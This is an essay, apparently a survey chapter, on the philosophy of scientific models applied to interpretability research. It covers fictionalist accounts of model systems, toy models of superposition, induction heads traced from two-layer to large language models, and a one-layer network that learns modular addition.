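Frigg (2010), in *Fiction in Science*, compares model systems to the characters and places in novels. His main example is the Newtonian model of the earth's orbit. The modeller assumes that only the sun's gravity acts on the earth, that both bodies are perfect spheres with evenly distributed mass, and that the sun is at rest. Newton's laws then give the equation r̈ = −G mₛ r / |r|³, where r is the earth's position relative to the sun, r̈ is its acceleration, mₛ is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The resulting orbit is an ellipse. The modeller then argues that the real sun and earth nearly meet the assumptions, and checks the ellipse against observations. No actual bodies meet the assumptions exactly,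 so in Frigg's view physicists who use the model describe an imaginary system, much as Flaubert described Emma Bovary.

This view builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a text prescribes what its readers should imagine and further rules determine what else follows. Friend (2019), in *The Fictional Character of Scientific Models*, stresses that what is true in a story depends on these prescriptions and not on what anyone actually imagines. It is true in the novel that Anna Karenina has a liver, though few readers think about it. For an idealised network, the rules are those of mathematics, which leave much less room for dispute than the conventions of novels. Anyone who accepts the description of an infinitely wide network can derive a linear differential equation from it, even though the description does not mention one.

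Frigg proposes that comparing a model with a target means comparing properties. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the proposal with Morris Zapp, a conceited professor in David Lodge's novel *Changing Places*. Zapp does not exist, so he is not actually conceited, but Lodge attributes a certain degree of conceit to him, and readers can compare that degree with the conceit of real professors. The comparison doesn't require two objects that both have the property, so Frigg can reject the first premise.

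Godfrey-Smith replies that models often involve properties that nothing has, such as infinite size, and that these may be just as puzzling as objects that do not exist. This reply is less damaging for infinitely wide networks than it first appears, because researchers compare the networks' outputs and errors rather than their widths. Nothing is infinitely wide, but many actual networks have an error rate of, for example, 3 per cent.

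Salis's more careful analysis puts "according to the model" before the part of a comparison that concerns the imaginary system. Adapted to networks, a comparison would be that there are two approximately equal error rates, e₁ and e₂, such that the finite network has e₁ and, according to the infinite-width model, the network has e₂. This statement can be straightforwardly true because it does not attribute an error rate to a nonexistent network. It does assume that numbers exist, which Salis accepts.

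The analysis also covers comparisons without definite numbers. Mark Sainsbury had objected to analyses of this kind with a variation on Kafka's story in which Gregor Samsa turns into a creature with a large, unspecified number of legs. Gregor then has more legs than Sainsbury, although no particular number is true in the story. Salis answers that the comparison only requires that there is some larger number, not that anyone can identify it. Claims based on toy models often take this form. Elhage and colleagues expected language models to represent more features than they have dimensions, but did not predict how many more.

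Friend argues that it would not help to treat model systems as abstract, merely possible or even "nonexistent" objects. Scientists would still have to work out which object a description picks out, and they could do so only by deriving what follows from the description, which they would have done anyway. The comparison would not become easier either. Friend adapts Anthony Everett's argument that a nonexistent coloured object reflects no light, and so is not coloured in the sense that a real one is.

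Jay Odenbaugh has a different worry, that anything modellers learn in a game of make-believe remains part of the make-believe. Salis responds that scientists can take a claim from the model, propose it as a hypothesis about the real system, and test it. This is a reasonable description of what scientists do, but it means that the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the test. The fiction views explain how a comparison with an imaginary system can be meaningful and even true, but not when a result about that system is a good reason to expect the same in a real system that nobody has yet measured.

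### Imagining things about the target itself

Another group of philosophers denies that a separate model system is needed. *Models, Sherlock Holmes and the Emperor Claudius* contrasts stories about invented people with historical novels. Readers of Robert Graves's *I, Claudius* are meant to imagine things about the real emperor Augustus, some of them true and others probably invented. Similarly, physicists using the Newtonian model are meant to imagine that the actual sun and earth are perfect spheres. Adam Toon and Arnon Levy have both defended versions of this view. On this account, a theorist who uses the infinite-width limit would take an actual network with a few thousand neurons per layer and imagine that it had infinitely many, so the only network involved would be one that exists.

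The versions differ over models that have no particular target, such as a general model of predators and prey. *Models, Sherlock Holmes and the Emperor Claudius* treats these as similar to stories about Sherlock Holmes and leaves the remaining puzzles to philosophers of fiction. Levy holds that all models are about real targets and can be informative because they are partially true. For example, a description of a body sliding down a frictionless plane may be true in what it implies about mass and velocity even though it is false about friction. One learns from the model by setting the false part aside.

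Salis objects that Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is not about any particular atom, and that it seems forced to say the model prescribes imaginings about one. The same is true of the superposition networks, which Elhage and colleagues did not design to represent any specific language model. Salis also objects that the view does not remove the need for comparison, because scientists still have to compare what they imagine about the target with what it is actually like, and that it may not always be possible to separate the true parts of a model from the false ones.

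This last objection is serious for the infinite-width limit. In the limit, the kernel that governs training stays exactly fixed, but the derivation of this result depends on the false assumption that the network is infinitely wide. The kernel of a wide but finite network changes a little, which is a different claim. The infinite-width result is useful because it is close to this claim, not because the claim is part of it.

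### Conditionals and approximation

Godfrey-Smith's 2019 account gives closeness the central role. Modelling, he argues, typically produces a conditional statement, which says how a system would behave if it met certain conditions. Godfrey-Smith accepts that modellers talk about imaginary systems as if they were objects, but thinks that a philosophical explanation can do without them. If A stands for the conditions and C for the behaviour, the reasoning from model to target proceeds in five steps:

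1. If a system met conditions A, it would show behaviour C.
2. If a system approximately met A, it would approximately show C.
3. Either this system does not approximately meet A, or it approximately shows C.
4. This system approximately meets A.
5. Therefore, it approximately shows C.

The approximate conditional does not follow logically from the exact one. Godfrey-Smith's example is a credit card number, which is useless if one digit is wrong. For a pendulum, though, the inference is reasonable. The ideal formula for the period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It holds exactly only for vanishingly small swings, but a swing of 10 degrees to each side lengthens the period by only about 0.2 per cent, while one of 90 degrees lengthens it by about 18 per cent. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on how quickly the behaviour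 changes as the conditions change.

It is not obvious what "approximately" means for infinitely wide networks, since no finite number is close to infinity in the ordinary sense. The mathematical notion of a limit provides an answer. A limit result can show that for any tolerance, there is a width beyond which networks are very likely to stay within that tolerance of the predicted behaviour. On this reading, the result is about finite networks, which people can build, and does not need to refer to an infinite one. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 paper describes a similar case in biology. Modellers like to speak of an infinite population that mates at random, but standard probability theory does not allow each of a countably infinite number of mates to have the same chance of being chosen. They could speak of a very large population instead, although some of their assumptions would then no longer apply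 exactly.

A limit result need not specify how wide a network must be for the limit to be a good approximation, so researchers need either a bound on the error or measurements. They also have to check every condition, because a network may meet only some of them. For example, Lee and colleagues found that the infinite-width theory breaks down with large learning rates or weight decay, and even a very wide network may be trained with either.

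Godfrey-Smith does not require the conditionals to be strictly true. He cites Alan Hájek's argument that most ordinary statements about what would have happened are false, because chance might have produced a different outcome. Even the claim that adding five marbles to seven on a table gives twelve depends on how marbles and tables behave. The problem is smaller for neural networks, whose outputs follow from their weights and inputs by arithmetic, apart from rounding. A statement about what a given network would do with a given input is therefore close to a mathematical truth. Statements about which weights training would produce are less secure, since the result can depend on the random starting weights.

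The superposition model is a good test of whether approximate fit is enough, because its best solution changes abruptly at a phase boundary. For two equally important features in one dimension, the boundary is at a density of 4/7, or about 0.571. The losses slightly to either side of this value are as follows.

| Density p | Loss if both features are stored | Loss if one is dropped | Better solution |
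|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1008 | 0.1077 | Store both |
| 0.59 | 0.1160 | 0.1096 | Drop one |

A researcher who knew the density only to within a few hundredths could predict the lowest loss fairly well, because it rises by only about 9 per cent between the two rows, but could not predict whether the network stores the second feature. The approximate conditional therefore holds for the loss but fails for whether the second feature is stored, which is the consequence that matters to interpretability research.

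Errors in the density matter little far from the boundary. If two equally important features have a true density of 0.01, a researcher who overestimates it tenfold will still correctly predict superposition. But the boundary also depends on importance. When the second feature has a small importance I relative to the first, the boundary lies at a density of roughly 2I, which is about 0.002 for a feature a thousandth as important as the first. If the features of a language model vary widely in importance and density, some of them will probably lie near a boundary, even if all are rare. The toy model would then poorly predict whether the language model stores a particular feature. It could still predict the total number of stored features well, since a mistake about one feature changes the total by only one.

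Godfrey-Smith also mentions robustness analysis, in which modellers check whether several models with different simplifications lead to the same outcome. If they do, modellers have more reason to expect that outcome in a real system, which differs from each model in its own way. Superposition passes this test fairly well, unlike the pentagons and tetrahedra. But if all of the models share an assumption, such as sparse features in their data, their agreement doesn't show that the outcome would occur without it.

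### Representation without resemblance

The remaining reply is that a model does not have to be similar to its target. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, discusses machine-learning models that scientists use to study the world, including a network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. The network receives images resized to 299 by 299 pixels and relies on whatever patterns in them predict the diagnosis, so neither its inputs nor its inner workings have much in common with a mole. If representation required similarity, the network would not represent moles, and it would be hard to explain how anyone could learn about melanoma from it.

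Sullivan answers that such networks work like the highly idealised toy models of other sciences. She adopts James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents its target if a suitable rule of interpretation turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move until a certain percentage of their neighbours are of the same kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model is not much like any real city, since moving costs nothing and there is no institutional racism. But under a suitable interpretation, the board's inevitable segregation yields the weaker claim that real cities are susceptible to segregation if their residents have even a mild preference for neighbours of their own kind. Similarly, a photograph with inverted colours looks less like its subject than an ordinary photograph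 does, but someone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it.

A similar rule could apply to the superposition experiments. The toy network stores both features whenever their density is below the boundary, and the rule would turn this result into the claim that networks with sparse features are susceptible to superposition. This claim can hold despite many differences between toy networks and language models. It is also harder to refute, because a language model without superposition could still have been susceptible to it.

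Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists do not use deep networks in this way. Users of Schelling's model interpret its pieces as residents and its squares as places to live, whereas users of a deep network generally run it, read off its prediction and draw a conclusion about the world without assigning meanings to its parts. Kieval draws on an account by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, which sets five conditions for a justified inference from a model. One condition is that scientists interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target, and Kieval argues that general-purpose networks do not meet it. Kieval thinks that the notion of representation would be close to trivial if any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another were enough for it.

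Kieval allows that a network can represent its target if its designers build knowledge of the target into the architecture. For example, the design of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, forces the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, which means that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Sullivan concedes that the right rule for interpreting a particular network may be unknown.

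Sullivan and Kieval both treat the network as a model of something else, such as moles or proteins, whereas in mechanistic interpretability the network is itself the target. Kieval notes that interpretability methods such as linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations) mainly explain the network's own activity, and describes them as "directed at the wrong target". This is a limitation for a scientist studying proteins, but explaining the network's activity is what an interpretability researcher wants. Sullivan expects scientists to need one mapping from the network's weights to understandable features and another from those features to the world, but interpretability researchers often need only the first.

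The condition that Kieval finds missing in deep networks is also much easier to meet when the model is a toy network. In the superposition experiments, for example, each column Wᵢ of the weight matrix stands for feature i. The translation to a language model is still incomplete, because researchers don't know in advance which direction in the language model, if any, corresponds to Wᵢ, or what that direction's density and importance are.

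An interpretive account answers the original objection, since a rule of translation requires neither shared properties nor an existing model system. But with enough freedom in choosing the rule, someone who already knows how a language model behaves can probably find one that translates almost any toy model into true claims about that language model. The comparison is therefore informative only if researchers fix the rule first and then check the claims it produces.

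### Which toy models have no instance

The objection does not apply to small trained networks, because they exist. Comparing one with a language model is like comparing two societies or two bridges, which Salis regards as unproblematic because both are ordinary physical systems. Both networks literally have the relevant properties, such as activations, weights and losses.

A small network that runs on a computer is a real instance of the class of systems to which language models belong, and not only a simulation of one, because a language model is itself a computation. A simulated population of rabbits, by contrast, contains no rabbits, and Godfrey-Smith finds it very strange when scientists say that a population is "inside the computer". The same network is only a simulation if the target is a brain, since an artificial neuron does not fire and has no firing rate. For that target, it makes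 sense that Godfrey-Smith counts neural networks with biologically unrealistic learning rules among the imaginary systems of science.

Compiled networks have instances too. Only idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, lack them, and researchers can use limits to restate results about idealised networks as claims about finite ones.

The existence of a toy network does not by itself make a comparison with it worthwhile. The philosopher Nelson Goodman criticised appeals to similarity, and Godfrey-Smith grants that everything is in some sense similar to everything else. The similarity has to be in relevant respects, which depend on the purpose of the comparison. For interpretability, these are the features the networks represent and the algorithms they carry out, which researchers have to find out case by case.

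### The imagined larger network

Elhage and colleagues imagined a larger network with one neuron per feature, but the results of their superposition experiments hold whether or not such a network exists. Its existence matters when researchers apply this picture to a language model and think of the model as a compressed version of a larger network. Nobody has trained that larger network, so one side of the comparison has no known instance.

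The larger network is not quite a missing system in Thomson-Jones's sense, because nobody knows from the outset that it can't be built. Godfrey-Smith recalls that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used an imaginary fluid to study lines of force, and took care to distinguish it from a hypothetical fluid, which might turn out to be real. The larger network seems closer to the hypothetical fluid, since someone may one day train one that fits the description.

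The replies to the objection also work here, at least to make the comparison meaningful. In Salis's terms, the language model has m dimensions and, according to the picture, the larger network has n neurons, with n greater than m. Stated as a conditional, the claim would be that a sufficiently large network trained on the same data would devote a neuron to each feature. This is very close to the definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues preferred, so part of the meaning of "feature" depends on the larger network.

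The conditional is hard to test because "sufficiently large" does not specify a size. If a network has no neuron for some proposed feature, a defender of the proposal can always answer that the network was too small. The infinite-width limit is much easier to test, because theorists can calculate what it implies and experimenters can measure how far a given finite network departs from it. Nobody can calculate the larger network's activations in advance. Nor can anyone say how close an actual model comes to having one neuron per feature, because researchers are still trying to find out how many features there are.

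Different larger networks can also correspond to the same small one. In the toy network that stores two features in one dimension, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. If h is 0.3, the features might be 0.3 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.2, or 1 and 0.7. The first pair is by far the most likely if features are rarely active together, but that is an assumption about the data and cannot be inferred from the hidden value. Even the number of features is uncertain, since the same dimension could hold two opposed features, such as positive and negative sentiment, or a single feature that runs from −1 to 1. Researchers know which description is right in the toy experiment because they generated the inputs, but in a language model the choice depends on what they assume about sparsity and what counts as one feature.

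### When the target is missing

The difficulty so far has been that a model system might not exist, but a model's target can also fail to exist. Salis mentions models of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials release, and Friend mentions mechanical models of the ether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. Someone could build a mechanical model of the ether out of real parts and study it in full detail, but there would still be no ether to learn about.

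Toy models of superposition could be in the same position. They assume that the input consists of discrete features, each either present to some degree or absent. If the activations of full-scale networks do not divide up in this way, and no list of separate directions describes what they represent, then the target of the toy model, a set of discrete features that share a smaller number of dimensions, does not exist. The toy networks and language models would still exist, as would the properties of text to which language models respond, such as being in French, and everything researchers have proved about the toy networks would remain true.

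None of the replies to the original objection helps if language models have no discrete features. It would still be true that sparse, discrete features lead to superposition, but language models would not even approximately meet that condition. Salis's analysis requires a value for the real system as well as one for the model, and the language model would have no number of features to compare with its number of dimensions. A rule of interpretation would have nothing to translate Wᵢ into. Analysing the toy network more thoroughly could not reveal the problem, because the toy network does have discrete features. The output of a sparse autoencoder would not reveal it directly either, because the method returns a list of directions whether or not the language model has discrete features.

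A target can also be missing to different degrees. In Bohr's model of the atom, electrons move around the nucleus on definite orbits, which quantum mechanics later showed do not exist. Frigg counts these orbits as useful fictions, and cites Alisa Bokulich's argument that they still help to explain some phenomena. Ernan McMullin, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes with approval, inferred that the model's structure must have had some approximate basis in the real atom, because it had successfully guided research for fifteen years. If discrete features turn out not to exist in full-scale networks, they might resemble Bohr's orbits, which were wrong in detail but close enough to the truth to be useful, or they might resemble phlogiston. Finding out which would require measurements in full-scale networks.

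## Attention circuits followed from two-layer to large language models

Toy language models are trained on ordinary text rather than the invented features used for the superposition networks. They learn to predict the next token, as large language models do, but have only a few layers. Researchers can therefore start with a circuit in a two-layer network and look for it in larger and larger ones. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text.

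### How attention moves information

To move information between token positions, an attention head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ at each position i by three weight matrices to produce a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores for position i and all earlier positions and divides each result by their total, which gives weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then adds the following to the stream at position i, where W_O is a fourth weight matrix:

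hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

If Aᵢⱼ is close to one, position i receives almost all its information from position j, and researchers say the head attends from i to j.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this formula has two separable parts. The query and key matrices form what they called the QK circuit, which determines where the information comes from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves and how that information affects the prediction. If the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear and therefore much easier to analyse.

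"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies transformers without MLPs, which it describes as a very dramatic simplification. In such a network, the logits (the scores that a final softmax turns into probabilities for the next token) are a sum of separate terms, one for each path from the input to the output.

### Networks with zero, one and two layers

A transformer with no layers encodes the current token with a matrix W_E and decodes it with a matrix W_U. Its prediction depends only on the current token and the product W_U W_E, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The product W_U W_E also appears in the formula for every larger transformer, where it represents the direct path that bypasses all the layers.

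With one layer of attention, an earlier token can also affect the prediction. Each head links an earlier token, the current token and the next token, a combination that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. For example, a head may raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in". The QK circuit relates the earlier token only to the current one, and the OV circuit relates it only to the next one. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were common in the weights of their one-layer networks.

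They understood how such a network's weights compute its output, but a person could not read through all the details. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV circuit of a single head is a table of 2.5 billion entries. Still, 10 of the 12 heads they examined could be summarized simply as mainly copying, meaning these heads raised the probability of the tokens they attended to.

A second layer allows composition, in which one head uses what an earlier head has written to the residual stream. In the two-layer network that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the only significant composition was between one first-layer head and the keys of a few second-layer heads, the induction heads. Most of the other heads worked like skip-trigrams.

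### An induction head step by step

Suppose that the text so far is "blue kite red drum blue" and that each word is one token. General statistics of English give little reason to expect "kite" next, but the earlier occurrence of "blue kite" does. The circuit produces this prediction in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and records which token was there.
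2. The induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "blue", and its keys from the records that the previous-token head has written. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends to that position.
3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "kite".

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Match with "blue"? |
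|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | kite | blue | yes |
| 3 | red | kite | no |
| 4 | drum | red | no |
| 5 | blue | drum | no |

If the text continues with "kite", the same steps predict "red", so the circuit can repeat a whole passage. An ordinary one-layer network cannot do this, because the key at position 2 would contain only the word "kite" and its position, with nothing to connect it to "blue".

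The size of the scores determines how exact the copying is. If the matching position has a score of 5 and the other four positions have a score of 0, the match receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 per cent, of the attention. With a score of 1, it receives only about 40 per cent. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses the circuit when attention has limited sharpness and finds that the circuit also gives some weight to contexts that match only in part. This resembles the smoothing that older statistical language models used for word sequences that were rare or absent in their training data.

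Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where normal patterns of language don't help prediction. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with the explanation, since the QK circuits favoured matching tokens and the OV circuits favoured copying.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a modified two-layer transformer and a minimal task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In the experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

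### The search in 34 models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because they couldn't reverse-engineer the weights of models with MLPs, they defined induction heads by how the heads behaved on repeated random tokens. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which they called prefix matching, and to raise that token's logit. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that it gives to that token.

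"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a reduction of 0.4 nats means assigning the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. The one-layer models showed none of these changes.

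The models' errors also changed as one would expect. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This evidence is only correlational. It is also weaker for the large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had at most 15 snapshots from the whole of training, compared with 200 for the small ones. They therefore carried out two interventions. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it:

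kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can match the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The experiment makes it likely that induction is sufficient for the improvement, but not that large models rely on induction.

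The other intervention was ablation, removing a head from a trained model and measuring the effect. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where in-context learning may also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models.

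For the largest model, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. Some heads that copied random tokens also attended to the corresponding word in a translation, or to earlier lines of the same type in an invented classification task. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they cover only a few tasks. They graded their evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
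|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Why intermediate sizes help, and what they leave open

Olsson and colleagues compared a series of models that first adds MLPs at the same depth and then increases the size in steps, which is close to Liu's advice to change one aspect at a time. The series separates some of the differences between a two-layer network and a 13-billion-parameter model, which differ in depth, width, training and the presence of MLPs. If they had compared only those two models, similar scores might have been a coincidence, and different scores would have been hard to explain.

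The measurements looked much the same across the series of models. If large models used a different mechanism, it would have to take over at some size without visibly affecting any of these measurements. Olsson and colleagues considered a shared mechanism the simplest explanation, but they classed this argument as an analogy and advised caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. The strength of the argument depends on whether their measurements would have detected a change in mechanism.

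In some cases they would not, because different circuits can produce the same score. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second type of induction head in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the example above, an earlier head would attend from the second "blue" to the first and copy its position, 1. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 2. This circuit would score just as well on repeated random tokens, but the two-layer explanation of how it works would be wrong. For instance, erasing the record at position 2 that "blue" came before "kite" would disable the original circuit but not this one.

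The prefix-matching score also covers only half of the definition of an induction head, because it leaves out copying. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its probability. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a probe based on prefix matching alone was worse than one that included copying at identifying the training examples that promote induction.

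Induction heads and in-context learning may instead have a common cause. The abrupt change may occur when a network first learns to combine heads from different layers. Large models have many more heads, so other combinations could account for most of their improvement. Olsson and colleagues regarded this as the most compelling alternative.

Finally, the circuit might be present in large models but matter less. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. The loss difference is measured from the 50th token, so it misses much of that advantage. It was about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, but this doesn't show that in-context learning fails to improve with size.

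### Tests of few-shot learning

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) supports this last possibility. Yin and Steinhardt studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

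The two groups hardly overlapped, but heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other. Some of the accuracy lost by removing all the top induction heads could therefore be due to removing function-vector heads among them. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

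Induction scores were about the same in small and large models, but ablations showed that the heads contributed less to few-shot learning as model size increased. Smaller comparisons also suggest that the score is a poor guide to the heads' importance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, but no statistically significant relationship between the score and the gain from context. With only eight models, it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

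Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with the earlier ablations, because few-shot accuracy and the loss difference measure different abilities. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The 2022 results are therefore still good evidence about the loss difference in small models, but no longer a good reason to think that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large ones.

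Induction heads might still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a billion-parameter model with less incentive to copy. They excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the data.

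After 5,000 training steps, this model repeated random sequences with an accuracy of 13.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5 per cent, so the poor copying was not due to having less data. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no abrupt change in training. But it scored 19.5 per cent on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, close to the ordinary model's 20.6 per cent. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, it did better than the ordinary model, scoring 22.1 per cent compared with 15.1 per cent.

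This is stronger evidence about development than any correlation, because Şahin and colleagues intervened in the training itself. It shows that few-shot learning does not require induction heads to form abruptly, but it does not rule out a role for the weaker induction heads that remained. The main results also come from one training run per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

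### What induction heads do in current models

Recent ablations suggest that induction heads have a narrower role, mainly supporting exact and ordered copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that several open language models strongly favour the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Removing induction heads weakened this tendency much more than removing random heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Removing the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words. They may be the more abstract induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described, although in that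 work the same heads did both literal and abstract copying.

Larger models may depend less on induction heads, even in tasks that suit the circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in three models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance, so it must have had some other way of using the context. This one comparison cannot show whether its size was the reason. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that in a model with 160 million parameters, some heads became stronger at induction as others weakened, whereas in one with 14 million parameters the heads mostly changed in the same direction. This is a reason to expect complications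 in larger models.

Besides size, the way a model gets its depth can affect which attention heads it relies on. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on the same data: a standard 3-billion-parameter model, one grown from a shallower network by repeatedly duplicating its layers, and one that applies some layers twice. The last two relied more heavily on induction heads than the standard model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens, although function-vector heads remained important.

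Models can also copy better with fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate component for copying. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Induction heads thus seem to be a common solution to a problem that ordinary transformers face in training, and they become less common when designers provide another.

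Their influence may also change during training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) measured how much a set of heads that favour copied answers contributed directly to the output of OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The contribution peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and fell below 0.10 nats by 336 billion. Olsson and colleagues had anticipated something like this, since they considered their case stronger for the period of abrupt change than for the end of training.

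### Nanda's case for toy language models

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the 2021 and the 2022 paper, has given two reasons for studying toy language models when the aim is to understand large ones. First, toy models may contain basic circuits that recur in larger models. This depends on whether different networks converge on the same algorithms, which researchers call universality. Second, researchers can learn from toy models how to analyse networks in general. Nanda was less sure of this benefit, but said the two-layer work had made his own understanding of attention much clearer.

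Induction heads are Nanda's main example of a recurring circuit, and researchers have since found them in every standard transformer described above that has more than one layer. Knowing about them also helped researchers work out the circuit for indirect object identification. But Nanda also thought that induction heads seemed to be a core mechanism behind few-shot learning, which now looks doubtful for larger models. So it is easier to find a toy circuit in a large model than to establish what it contributes there.

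His second reason depends less on extrapolation. Splitting a head into a QK and an OV circuit follows from the formula for attention, so it is valid for a standard head in a model of any size. The split is less useful where MLPs perform much of the computation. Elhage and colleagues noted that MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that many heads interact with them, so analyzing attention alone can explain only a small part of a large model.

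Nanda warned that toy models can mislead because some techniques that work well in them generalise less well. Direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head adds to a particular token's logit, is probably one of these. In an attention-only network, a head in the last layer affects only the output, so the method captures its whole effect. In an ordinary transformer, the MLP that follows can transform what the head has written, and the method misses that part. Nanda guessed that lessons from toy models generalise well enough to justify a good deal of exploration, provided that researchers carefully test each lesson in larger models.

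## Algorithms found in small arithmetic networks and looked for in language models

Researchers found induction heads in networks trained on text. Networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter comparison with language models, because researchers can list every possible input and try to work out the complete algorithm from the weights. They can then check whether a language model, which learned arithmetic from text, adds numbers the same way.

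### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

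The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The trained network places each number t on several circles, at the points (cos(wt), sin(wt)). Each circle has its own frequency w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number. The attention and MLP layers then find the position of the sum on each circle with two identities from school trigonometry:

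cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

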